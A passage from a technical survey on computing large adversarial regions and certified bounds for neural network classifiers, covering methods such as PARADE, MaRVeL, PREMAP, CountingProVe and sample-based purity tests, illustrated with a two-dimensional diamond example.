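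Existing tools could in principle provide the missing upper bound. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses linear relaxation to approximate a preimage, the set of inputs that produce a given set of outputs. For outputs where the target class has the highest score, the preimage within the allowed changes is the adversarial set. A linear upper bound on the margin gives an inequality that every adversarial input must satisfy. The largest box that satisfies this inequality is at least as large as the largest adversarial box, and the concave program for polyhedra can find it.

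In the diamond example, the allowed perturbation set is the square from −1 to 3 in both coordinates. The relaxation's usual choice of lower lines gives the upper function 1 − x₁ − x₂. The largest box in the square with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5], with area 2.25. This area is an upper bound on the area of the best box, so PARADE's box of area 0.48 is at least 21% as large as the best one. Other valid lower lines give the remaining three sides of the diamond. Using all four sides reduces the upper bound to 1 and raises the guarantee to 48%.

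This combination is an inference from the two methods, and it might not work well for images. If the upper function is positive for every allowed change, the upper bound is the size of the whole set, such as 10^2147 images. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to compute tighter outer bounds. Its algorithm, INVPROP, runs on a graphics processor without a linear programming solver, and branch and bound can make it more precise. INVPROP is now part of α,β-CROWN.

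The outer bound would still need slanted sides, because the smallest box around the diamond in d dimensions has d^d times the volume of the largest box inside it. With 784 pixels, that factor is about 10^2269, so even a perfect result would look terrible compared with an outer box.

### Later work

PARADE doesn't appear to have a direct successor from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work approximates whole preimages with collections of polyhedra and, unlike PARADE, measures how much of the set they cover. *PREMAP* (2024) aimed to cover 75% of the estimated preimage volume for neural network controllers and did so for every input region size it tested. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) allows a limited share of wrong points in exchange for a guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the result covers enough of the preimage. But covering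 most of a set with many pieces doesn't identify the largest single box inside it. Chehade and colleagues use LEVIS to look for large single regions, but only safe ones.

Dimitrov and colleagues said in 2022 that PARADE could not yet handle datasets such as ImageNet because the verifiers it relied on could not, and they expected it to benefit from better ones. Verifiers have since improved enough to prove some properties of an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. But there seem to be no published PARADE results that use these newer verifiers, so the largest network with published PARADE results is still one with 62,464 neurons.

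α-CROWN should be easy to substitute for DeepPoly because it produces a linear function of the same form. A verifier that branches is harder to use, since it produces a separate linear function for each subproblem, and PARADE would need a rule for combining them into one cut.

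## Enlarging a region until it cannot grow

PARADE starts with a box that is too large and cuts it down. The opposite strategy starts from one adversarial input and pushes the sides of a box outward until none can move further. The result is an inclusion-maximal region, which is much easier to find than the largest one but can be much smaller.

A box in d dimensions has 2d sides, and the simplest method moves them outward one at a time. For each side, it first uses a complete verifier to check whether the box would stay adversarial if that side moved to the edge of the allowed perturbation set. If it would not, the method finds the side's limit by bisection, as for the radius of a ball. This works because every box inside an adversarial box is also adversarial, so each side has a single limit.

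One pass over the sides is enough. If moving a side one more step would add a correctly classified input to the region, that step would still add it after the other sides have moved outward.

Suppose each side of a box around a 784-pixel image can move by up to 31 brightness levels. Binary search finds each side's limit among the 32 possible positions in five calls to the verifier, so the 1,568 sides need 7,840 calls, which take a little over two hours at one second each. In general, a box over d inputs needs 2d times as many calls as there are binary digits in a side's position. Finding the largest box around a given input is Sigma-2-hard, but finding one that can't grow takes only a polynomial number of coNP checks.

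The search can stop too early if its verifier uses linear bounds, because such a verifier sometimes rejects an adversarial box but accepts a larger one.

### How much a greedy box can miss

In the diamond example, suppose the search starts at the origin and extends x₁ first. With x₂ fixed at 0, x₁ can run from −1 to 1, which takes the box to two corners of the diamond. Extending the box in x₂ by any amount would then take it outside the diamond, so the search ends with [−1, 1] × {0}, which has zero area. Extending x₂ first also produces a box with zero area.

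Growing all four sides together works much better here. The box [−r, r] × [−r, r] stays adversarial until r reaches 1/2, where its area is 1, the largest possible.

Joint growth depends on how the coordinates are scaled, though. If the margin is 1 − 10|x₁| − |x₂|, the box stops growing at r = 1/11, with an area of about 0.033. All four corners are then on the edge of the adversarial set, so no side can move outward. The largest box in the set is [−0.05, 0.05] × [−0.5, 0.5], with an area of 0.1.

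Another remedy is to restart the search from different adversarial inputs. If the search in the diamond starts at (a, b) and extends x₁ first, the final area is 4|b|(1 − |b|). A random starting point gives an area of 2/3 on average and has a 32% chance of giving at least 0.9, so ten restarts would almost certainly find a box with an area of at least 0.9.

Restarts help less as the number of dimensions grows. For the d-dimensional diamond, the same calculation gives an average volume of 2·d!·d^d/(2d)! times the largest. This ratio is 3% in ten dimensions and about 10^−131 in 784. So in 784 dimensions, the chance that a restart finds a region with at least 1% of the largest volume is below 10^−128.

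If the box has to contain the starting point, that point also limits how large the box can get. Attacks often stop just past the class boundary, at a point such as (0.9, 0.05). No adversarial box that contains this point has an area above 0.36, whatever order the sides grow in.

### Widening an explanation

Research on explaining classifiers uses the same greedy method. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* widens the fixed values of a sufficient reason one at a time. For each coordinate, the algorithm first tries the end of its range. If that could change the class, the algorithm instead moves outward in steps of a chosen size δ or uses bisection.

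One example is a classifier that grades students. The final score is the larger of a research mark R and the weighted sum 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, where Q, X and H are the marks for a quiz, an exam and homework. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 gets a B, and the values of Q and R alone guarantee it.

The algorithm widens Q first, in steps of 0.2. Q can rise only to 6.6 because, if the exam and homework marks are both 10, a quiz mark of 6.6 gives a score of 8.98, while 6.8 gives 9.04, which is an A. Q can fall to 0 because R alone keeps the score at 8. The algorithm then widens R to the interval from 7 to 8.8. Every student with Q between 0 and 6.6 and R between 7 and 8.8 gets a B, whatever the other two marks are.

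Starting from a sufficient reason amounts to growing some coordinates before others. The coordinates outside the reason get their full range first, and those in it share whatever room is left. If each coordinate in the diamond could only range from −1 to 1, fixing x₂ = 0 would be a sufficient reason at the origin (ignoring ties), and the inflated box would again have zero area.

The experiments used random forests of 100 decision trees on 38 datasets, and computing an inflated explanation took 7 seconds on average. Unlike a ReLU network, a forest compares each input with a finite list of thresholds, so the algorithm only has to try the intervals between them.

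*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) applied the idea to ReLU networks and made two improvements. Its first method, Onestep, finds each limit with a single mixed-integer program instead of a series of checks. To move an upper side, the program finds the lowest value of that coordinate at which the class can change while the other coordinates stay within their current intervals. Onestep then places the side just below this value. Each program is harder to solve than one check, but a box needs only two per coordinate.

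Onestep still lets the first coordinates take too much room. The second method, Twostep, first moves each side only a fraction p of the way to its limit, then extends each side as far as it can go in a second pass. With p = 1/2, Twostep turns the flat box in the diamond into [−3/4, 3/4] × [−1/4, 1/4], with area 0.75. No other p gives a larger area from that starting point.

| Order of growth | Area from (0, 0) | Area from (0.3, 0.2) |
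|---|---|---|
| x₁ fully, then x₂ (Onestep) | 0 | 0.64 |
| x₂ fully, then x₁ | 0 | 0.84 |
| x₁ halfway, x₂ halfway, then both fully (Twostep) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| All sides together, each until it is stuck | 1 | 0.99 |

On 12 datasets, Rocha Filho and colleagues found that Twostep's boxes covered up to 72.6% more instances than Onestep's, while computing time rose by about 56%. Leaving some room for the later coordinates seems well worth the extra computing time.

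### Letting gradients choose the shape

Growing the region in a fixed order does not account for how much each coordinate affects the margin. The gradient method of Liu and colleagues does, by adjusting all the widths at once. It penalises a margin below the required value and increases the penalty after each round of gradient steps if the certified margin is still too small. The optimiser therefore reduces the widths where doing so raises the margin most.

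The gain over boxes with equal sides was modest for networks trained in the ordinary way. On a handwritten-digit network with three hidden layers of 100 units, the geometric mean of the half-widths over all pixels rose from 0.0295 to 0.0349, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. For a network of the same size trained to resist attacks, it rose from 0.069 to 0.168. Over 784 pixels, the first gain multiplies the volume by about 10^57 and the second by about 10^302.

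Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the resistant network's class boundary runs almost parallel to some pixel axes, so those pixels can vary widely without greatly reducing how far the others can vary. They also found that boxes around different images have very similar proportions. The average cosine similarity between two boxes' lists of widths was 0.98 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for a resistant one, compared with about 0.75 for random lists. They suggest using these proportions as a starting point for new images. Joint growth could also use them, by enlarging a box with these proportions instead of a cube.

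The final box usually isn't inclusion-maximal. Its certified bound is pessimistic, and both sides of each interval must be equally far from the centre, so an interval stops growing when one side reaches its limit, even if the other could extend further.

### MaRVeL

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, replaced the loose bound with a mixed-integer verifier. Such a verifier has no useful gradient of its own because some of its variables can only be 0 or 1, so their system, MaRVeL, uses the inputs that the verifier finds instead.

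MaRVeL looks for safe boxes, so the margin is how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. To find the lowest margin in a box, the verifier must find an input that has it, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call a weakest point. The network is easy to differentiate at a single input, and the gradient there shows which way to move the box to raise its lowest margin.

MaRVeL starts with a box that contains only the original input and repeats three steps:

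1. DeepPoly rules out the competing classes that clearly can't win anywhere in the box. The mixed-integer verifier then finds the lowest margin and the weakest points for each of the others.
2. If the box passes, MaRVeL stores it. If it fails, MaRVeL returns to the last box that passed and freezes the sides that let in the counterexample.
3. MaRVeL moves the sides that are still free by a small step. The step combines the gradient of the box's total width with the gradient of the margin at the weakest points.

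The diamond shows how the two gradients work together, if we treat its inside as the safe class. From (0.3, 0.2), the first gradient moves all four sides outward equally, because this increases the total width fastest. The second gradient pushes every side down or to the left, because the weakest point is the upper right corner, where the margin's gradient is (−1, −1). MaRVeL initially gives the two gradients almost equal weight, so they nearly cancel for the upper and right sides and reinforce each other for the lower and left sides. The box therefore first grows towards the centre of the diamond, where there is more room.

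Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the final box is inclusion-maximal if the verifier is exact, the steps are small, MaRVeL freezes as few sides as possible after each failure, and the run ends because every side is frozen or at the end of its range. In the experiments, MaRVeL instead froze every side that the counterexample had crossed, because freezing fewer sides was too slow. Within an hour, rules that froze fewer sides reached at most 80% of the average width this rule achieved. The verifier also encoded at most 200 units per layer exactly and stopped after 100 seconds per problem. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the reported boxes.

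#### Results on images and malware

The table gives the average box width over 50 inputs per network, with a limit of one hour per input. The uniform boxes have equal sides and come from the same mixed-integer verifier as MaRVeL's boxes.

| Network | Hidden units | Liu and colleagues | Uniform box | MaRVeL | MaRVeL's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in PDF files | 100 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 42 min |
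| Malware in PDF files | 200 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 28 min |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.196 | 42 min |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 0.022 | 0.068 | 0.10 | 33 min |
| Clothing | 100 | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.191 | 47 min |
| Clothing | 500 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 22 min |
| Small photographs | 800 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 21 min |

MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of the two earlier methods, Liu and colleagues' method and an extension that lets the two sides of an interval differ, but MaRVeL took about 20 times as long. Much of the gain comes from the verifier, since even uniform boxes were 3.3 times as wide with the mixed-integer verifier as with CROWN. MaRVeL's boxes were 1.3 to 3.1 times as wide as uniform boxes from the same verifier, and 1.2 to 5.9 times as wide on five convolutional networks with up to 4,368 units.

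The more precise boxes also changed which pixels appeared most important. The earlier methods gave the widest intervals to the background, while MaRVeL gave some of the widest to pixels in the object.

#### Comparison with a known optimum

For images, nobody knows how wide the best box is. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen therefore also used a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and ten classes. This let them trace all the class boundaries around a point by testing a fine grid, then list every inclusion-maximal box and pick the widest. A grid with steps of 0.01 from −1 to 1 in each dimension has about 40,000 points for two inputs, but would have about 10^1806 for 784 pixels.

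Over 100 inputs, the average width of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the optimum, while earlier methods reached at most 26%. In one run, the top side reached the end of its range at step 25. At step 89, a counterexample at the lower right froze the right and bottom sides, and one step later another at the lower left froze the last side.

However, average width is a poor guide to volume, as is the total width that PARADE maximises. In the diamond, the flat box [−1, 1] × {0} has the same average width as the largest box but no area. A box with a result of 93% can therefore have an arbitrarily small share of the largest possible area, and boxes that are 5.1 times as wide on average need not have a larger volume.

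MaRVeL could search for adversarial boxes too, but there seem to be no published results for this.

### Searching for the largest box itself

In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) computed the exact largest box around an input, for classifiers made of many decision trees, to measure how much volume greedy growth loses.

The algorithm uses two solvers. The first finds the largest box that contains the input and avoids all the counterexamples found so far. The second searches that box for a new counterexample. If it finds one, every later box must have at least one side between that counterexample and the input. The first box with no counterexample is the largest possible, because every larger box around the input contains a known one.

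Suppose we run this on the diamond, starting from the origin, with box ends restricted to −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. The first proposal is the whole square from −1 to 1, with area 4. The counterexample (0.6, 0.6) forces the upper end of x₁ or x₂ down to 1/2, so the next proposal has area 3. The proposals might have areas 4, 3, 3, 2.25, 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and the ninth is the largest box that fits inside the diamond. Each rejected proposal also gives an upper bound on the answer, a bound that PARADE and MaRVeL don't provide.

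Izza and colleagues tested 12 datasets with 3 to 21 features. For random forests, the largest box covered on average 1.02 to 10.7 times as much of the input space as the inflated explanation, depending on the dataset. For boosted trees, another kind of tree ensemble, the range was 1.01 to 13.3. The gap was much larger for some individual inputs. For one input with only six features, the largest box was 98,379 times the size of the inflated explanation.

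With the faster of two solvers, every random-forest search finished within the 15-minute limit, and the average time per dataset ranged from 0.14 seconds to about three minutes. But in the worst case, the number of proposals grows exponentially with the number of features and also with the number of thresholds per feature. A dataset with 13 features already needed 141 proposals on average.

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound that takes less computation. The method varies one coordinate at a time, keeps the others fixed at the input's values, and records how far each can go before the prediction changes too much. Every valid box around the input must lie inside the box formed by these ranges. When the input is at the origin of the diamond, this outer box is the smallest box that contains the whole diamond. In high dimensions,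 that is far too large to be a useful bound.

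## Dividing the input space and collecting adversarial pieces

A search that grows a region from one adversarial input explores only the neighbourhood of that input. Another approach covers the whole allowed perturbation set by cutting it into boxes, running a verifier on each box, and keeping the boxes that contain only adversarial inputs.

### Halving boxes until each one is settled

The method uses a complete verifier to check whether a box contains any adversarial inputs and whether it contains any that aren't adversarial. It discards the box if none of the inputs are adversarial and keeps it if all of them are. If the box contains both kinds, the method cuts it in half and checks each half the same way.

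Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never give a negative output. The input (1, 0) gives −5, which violates this requirement. An ordinary verifier would stop there, but the halving continues until the inputs in each box either all meet the requirement or all violate it. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the violating boxes contain 8,951 of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%.

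In the diamond example, the method starts with the square from −1 to 3 in both coordinates. After it halves each coordinate once, only [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] contains adversarial inputs. Halving again separates the four quadrants. From then on, every mixed square splits into one adversarial quarter, one harmless quarter and two mixed ones (ignoring ties).

| Side of the smallest boxes | Adversarial boxes | Their total area | Mixed boxes | Their total area |
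|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 1.5 | 16 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 28 | 1.75 | 32 | 0.5 |

The last row proves that the diamond's area is between 1.75 and 2.25. Some mixed boxes will always remain, because some box always straddles the slanted edge. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* notes that a naive algorithm would keep cutting such boxes forever. VERAPAK stops when it has used up a fixed budget. Its developers wrote a machine-checked proof that the cutting always ends and that the pieces neither overlap nor leave gaps. The proof covers a model that uses exact real numbers, so they tested the Python code separately.

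A grid also guarantees that the method stops, since a box with a single grid point can't be mixed. Digital images come with a natural grid, but for other inputs someone has to choose the step size. A coarse grid saves little time and can be very inaccurate. In one test by Marzari and colleagues, rounding inputs to one decimal place instead of three widened the range of possible answers from about 3 percentage points to 65, while the time fell only from 242 to 213 minutes. If the verifier checks only the grid points, its result doesn't cover the inputs between them, so an adversarial box may still contain harmless inputs.

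The pieces show where the adversarial inputs are, as well as how many there are. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used a tool called ProVe to map adversarial inputs for thousands of networks trained to navigate. They were sometimes concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing would probably have missed them. ProVe stops at a chosen precision and overestimates the unsafe part, so some pieces on its map may include inputs that aren't adversarial.

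### Why exact counting is #P-complete

The underlying problem, which Marzari and colleagues call #DNN-Verification, is to count the inputs that meet one condition and for which a given network's output meets another. Here, the input must lie in the allowed perturbation set and the margin must be positive. Dividing the count by the number of allowed inputs gives what they call the violation rate.

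On a grid, this problem is in #P because running the network once is enough to check one input. To show that it is also #P-hard, Marzari and colleagues use the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks. The translation must preserve the number of solutions, because the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete.

This one does if every input must be 0 or 1. With the margin that is positive where the formula holds, the adversarial inputs are exactly the satisfying assignments. In the earlier example with four variables and three clauses, each clause rules out 2 of the 16 assignments, and no assignment violates two clauses, so the formula has 10 solutions and the network has 10 adversarial inputs. An efficient way to count adversarial inputs would also efficiently count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, and that counting problem is #P-complete.

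Listing the adversarial set as separate boxes is at least as hard as counting, since adding up the sizes of the boxes gives the count. Some sets have no short list, such as the one with 2^d separate boxes in the section on shapes. Listing every inclusion-maximal box is even less practical. In the diamond, [−a, a] × [a − 1, 1 − a] is inclusion-maximal for every a strictly between 0 and 1, so the list would be infinite. A grid makes the list finite but not necessarily short.

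The halving method also becomes slow with only a few inputs. With d inputs, if the boundary of the adversarial set is reasonably smooth, halving every side of each box multiplies the number of mixed boxes by about 2^(d−1). With five inputs that is a factor of 16, so ten rounds could produce about 10^12 mixed boxes. Marzari and colleagues timed exact counting on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. It took 196 to 234 minutes with two inputs and didn't finish within 24 hours with five.

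### CountingProVe's random halving

Marzari and colleagues therefore built CountingProVe, which follows one random path through the halving process instead of exploring every branch. Each run has five steps:

1. Sample adversarial inputs in the current box and find their median along one coordinate.
2. Cut the box at the median, so that each part holds about half of the sampled adversarial inputs.
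3. Keep one part at random, each with probability 1/2.
4. After s cuts, count the adversarial inputs in the remaining box exactly.
5. Multiply the count by 2^s to undo the halving, then divide it by 2^β, where β is a small positive number that provides a safety factor.

CountingProVe repeats this t times and keeps the lowest result as a lower bound on the number of adversarial inputs.

The bound holds even when the cuts are uneven. Suppose a box holds 100 adversarial inputs and a cut puts 90 on one side and 10 on the other. Doubling the count then gives 180 or 20 with equal probability, so the average is still 100. In general, each adversarial input remains after s cuts with probability 1/2^s, and multiplying the count by 2^s makes the average correct. Uneven cuts spread the results more widely, which lowers the smallest one. In this example, several runs would almost certainly give a bound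 of about 20, which is correct but too low to be very useful.

The safety factor lowers the average result to the true number divided by 2^β. Since the result is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that one run overestimates the true number with probability at most 2^−β. The lowest of t independent runs is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2^−7, or about 0.8%.

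Running the same procedure on the harmless inputs gives an upper bound on the adversarial ones. Marzari and colleagues give the resulting interval a confidence of at least 99%, but their argument covers each end separately. The probability that both ends are correct is at least 98.4%.

For a network with two inputs and a true violation rate of 55.22%, using fewer runs with a larger β keeps the confidence about the same but widens the interval.

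| β | Runs | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 minutes |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 seconds |

In the last row, the safety factor accounts for almost all of the interval's width. Dividing 55.22% by 2^1.5 gives 19.5%, which is close to its lower end.

The main test used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, and recommend the action with the lowest score. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. On 34 of these networks, the exact counter didn't finish within 24 hours. CountingProVe took about four hours per network, and its intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average.

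For one network, the interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues convert the lower end into at least 23,547 input points, but that count is for a grid with only two input variables and 1,001 values for each. With five variables, the same percentage would be about 2 × 10^13 points.

The intervals are less informative when violations are rare. For another network, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 0% and 2.54%, whereas α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that there were no violations.

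### Bounds that hold with certainty

Exact counters have since become faster. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) used a parallel counter called ProVe_SLR to compute exact violation rates for ACAS Xu networks, and CountingProVe's lower bounds were consistent with these rates.

Finishing the count is often unnecessary. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) keeps a running lower and upper bound, as in the table for the diamond. The lower bound is the total share of the boxes proved to satisfy a condition, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total share of the boxes proved to violate it. The algorithm works on the unsettled boxes with the largest share first and checks them with CROWN's linear bounds. The volume of a box is easy to compute, so both bounds hold with certainty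 whenever the algorithm stops.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge if the algorithm keeps cutting along every coordinate and if the inputs where the classes tie have zero volume. The cutting rule in their experiments doesn't meet the first condition, but they report that a variant that meets it is about as fast. They don't account for rounding errors when adding up the boxes. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, their method took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, reportedly took 33 minutes, even though Boetius and colleagues used a less powerful computer.

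An upper bound on the adversarial set's volume is also an upper bound on the volume of the largest adversarial region. The bound is useful mainly when the network has few inputs, because in high dimensions even the largest box may fill only a tiny share of the set, as in the diamond.

### The largest piece is not the largest region

The halving method cuts a box at its midpoint, which may be in the middle of the best region. In the diamond, it cuts at 0 in both coordinates. These cuts divide the largest box, [−1/2, 1/2] × [−1/2, 1/2], into four pieces of area 1/4. No later piece is larger, so picking the largest piece gives a quarter of the best possible area, however long the method runs.

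The loss grows quickly with the number of inputs. A box with nonzero volume can't fit inside the diamond if it spans the whole range from −1 to 1 in any coordinate, so the method has to cut every coordinate at 0. In d dimensions, the largest piece therefore has at most 1/2^d of the largest box's volume. With ten inputs, that is less than 0.1%.

Merging neighbouring pieces can repair some of this damage without more calls to the verifier. If two adversarial boxes share a complete face, their union is a larger adversarial box. Merging the four central pieces in the diamond restores the largest box exactly.

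The order of merging matters, though. If three equal squares form an L, the corner square can merge with either of the others, but either merge rules out the other. One of those merges could lead to a much larger box. A good search must therefore consider many combinations, and may also have to split some pieces again. For example, the box [−3/4, 3/4] × [−1/4, 1/4] contains only half of each central piece.

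We can avoid choosing an order by dividing everything into equal cells and looking for the largest box made only of adversarial cells. With two inputs this is easy, and it can also show how close the result is to the optimum. A box made of adversarial cells is a proven adversarial region, so its area is a lower bound on the largest area. No adversarial box can enter a harmless cell, so the largest box that avoids all the harmless cells gives an upper bound. For the diamond, these are the results:

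| Side of a cell | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 1.25 |

Dividing the input space and collecting the adversarial pieces addresses the original problem directly, but it is practical only for networks with very few inputs. Cutting each pixel's range in half once would produce 2^784 cells for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. Even if the cells were available, finding the largest adversarial box among them would be much like the NP-hard problem of finding the largest empty box among points.

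### Covering the set with polyhedra

Collecting only whole boxes wastes a lot of computation along slanted boundaries. Preimage approximation collects polyhedra instead. If a box fails the check, the method keeps the part of the box where the linear lower bound L is positive and discards the rest.

In the diamond example, L is −1 everywhere on the square from −1 to 1, so the first attempt finds nothing. After the method cuts the square at 0 in both coordinates, L equals the margin in each quadrant, and the method keeps four triangles. They cover the whole diamond except its edge, where the classes tie, while 28 boxes cover only 87.5% of it.

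*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced an algorithm of this kind because computing the exact preimage takes time exponential in the number of neurons. *PREMAP* extended it. The algorithm repeats these steps until it reaches a target coverage or runs out of time:

1. Estimate, from random samples, how much of the wanted set is still missing in each part of the input space, and pick the part where most is missing.
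2. Split that part, either by halving one input's range or by treating a hidden unit as on in one half and off in the other.
3. Compute an L for each competing class in both halves, and keep the polyhedron where every L is at least 0.
4. Adjust the slopes of the relaxation's lower lines to make the polyhedron larger.

Ordinary verification adjusts the slopes to raise the lowest value of L, but in step 4 a large polyhedron can be more useful even if L is very low in one corner. Estimating the polyhedron's volume by counting samples gives no useful gradient, because a small change in slope usually moves no sample across the boundary. PREMAP therefore gives each sample a score that rises smoothly with the value of L at that sample.

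#### Coverage and running time

On a parking problem with two inputs, PREMAP covered about 94.5% of the wanted set with four polyhedra in 1.1 seconds, while an exact method needed 13 polyhedra and 53 minutes. On the largest controller tested, with two hidden layers of 256 units, PREMAP needed 677 polyhedra and almost ten minutes to cover 75% of the largest input region.

The tests on handwritten digits used a network with six layers of 100 units. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

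| Allowed changes | Pixels that can change | Estimated coverage | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 0.07 | 784 | 75.6% | 40 | 29 s |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.09 | 784 | 75.1% | 563 | 366 s |
| Any values in a 4 × 4 patch at the centre | 16 | 42.7% | 678 | 514 s |
| Any values in an 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 56 | 21.4% | 954 | 677 s |

The difficulty depends more on how many hidden units can switch than on how many pixels can change. Small changes to all 784 pixels were easier to handle than arbitrary changes to 16 pixels at the centre.

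*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* introduces PREMAP2, which is better at choosing which hidden unit to split because it estimates how much error each unit's relaxation causes. It also draws new samples when a part of the input space has too few left. The tests used traffic signs with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels and aimed for 90% coverage within ten minutes.

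| Method | Target reached, fully connected network | Target reached, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| The method of Boetius and colleagues | 29% | 13% |

The last method was at a disadvantage because it splits only the inputs, which works poorly when there are many of them.

#### What these methods prove

Every polyhedron comes with a proof that, apart from rounding errors, all its inputs have the wanted output. The coverage figures are estimates from random samples, because computing the exact volume of a polyhedron is #P-hard. PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals to these estimates. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

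An estimated coverage of 100% therefore doesn't prove that nothing is missing. In one test on a handwritten digit, α,β-CROWN failed to determine whether the network was robust, while PREMAP reported full coverage of the allowed changes after three seconds. A small set of adversarial inputs could still lie between the samples. Boetius and colleagues also prove their volumes, but their method needs many boxes to approximate a slanted boundary.

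The image results above also concern the correctly classified inputs, not the adversarial ones. The same algorithm works for the adversarial set, but that set may be much smaller. If fewer than one in a million allowed inputs were adversarial, 2,000 random samples would almost certainly include none, and PREMAP could not estimate its coverage or choose which part to split next.

Outer bounds can also identify adversarial inputs, because every input outside an outer bound on the correctly classified set must be adversarial. The PREMAP paper used this idea to obtain inner bounds from INVPROP, the outer-bound method of Kotha and colleagues. On the largest controller, INVPROP covered 44% of the wanted set in 361 seconds, and PREMAP covered 77% in 13 seconds.

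However, an outer bound can look accurate and still exclude no adversarial inputs. If the network classifies 95% of the allowed inputs correctly, the whole allowed set is only about 5% larger than the correctly classified part. Using the whole set as the bound would therefore meet PREMAP2's usual target of at most 10% excess, even though it excludes no inputs.

#### From polyhedra to a large box

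The largest adversarial box may not lie within any single polyhedron, because the splits can cut through it just as halving can. The concave program from the section on shapes can find the largest box in each polyhedron, which is feasible for a few hundred polyhedra. The largest of these boxes can then serve as a starting point for growth.

In the diamond, the program finds the box [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2] in the upper right triangle. The box's upper and right sides cannot move outward, but its other two sides can move out to −1/2, which gives the largest box in the diamond. In other networks this expansion could stop much earlier, and none of these papers tests the program and the expansion together.

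## Using samples and accepting a small share of error

A verifier has to account for every input in a box, which takes too long for many networks. A much faster test runs the network on random inputs from the box and accepts the box if all of them are adversarial. This test can show with high confidence that the box's purity, the adversarial share of its volume, is at least a chosen number R, but it can't prove that every input in the box is adversarial.

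Lowering the required purity also allows larger boxes. In the diamond, the largest square box centred on the origin has area 1. With R = 0.995, its corners may stick out slightly, so its area can grow to about 1.11.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a box has purity p, and p is below R. A random input from the box is adversarial with probability p, so n independent ones are all adversarial with probability p^n, which is less than R^n. If R^n is at most δ, the test therefore wrongly accepts such a box with probability below δ. Solving for n gives

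n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.995 and 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001), the right side is 1,378.1, so 1,379 samples are enough. The statistician Samuel Wilks derived this bound, 1 − Rⁿ = confidence, in the early 1940s. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, though each sample takes longer to run on a larger network.

| Required purity | Samples for 99% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
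|---|---|---|
| 99% | 459 | 688 |
| 99.5% | 919 | 1,379 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 99.9999% | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

No finite number of samples can establish a purity of 100%.

The test rejects a box if even one sample is harmless, so with 1,379 samples, a box of purity 99.9% passes only 25% of the time. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) sets out the general form of Wilks's method, which can allow a few harmless samples. Allowing one raises the number of samples needed from 1,379 to 1,843.

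### Testing many boxes

The 99.9% confidence applies to the test, not to the boxes that pass it. Suppose a search tests 10,000 boxes, all with purity just below the required 99.5%. Each passes with a probability of almost 0.001, so about ten boxes are accepted, and all of them are below the required purity.

Reaching 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 tests together requires 3,216 samples per box. This is only 2.3 times the number needed for a single box, because the chance of a wrong acceptance falls exponentially with the number of samples. The correction for multiple tests must include every box tested, even those rejected.

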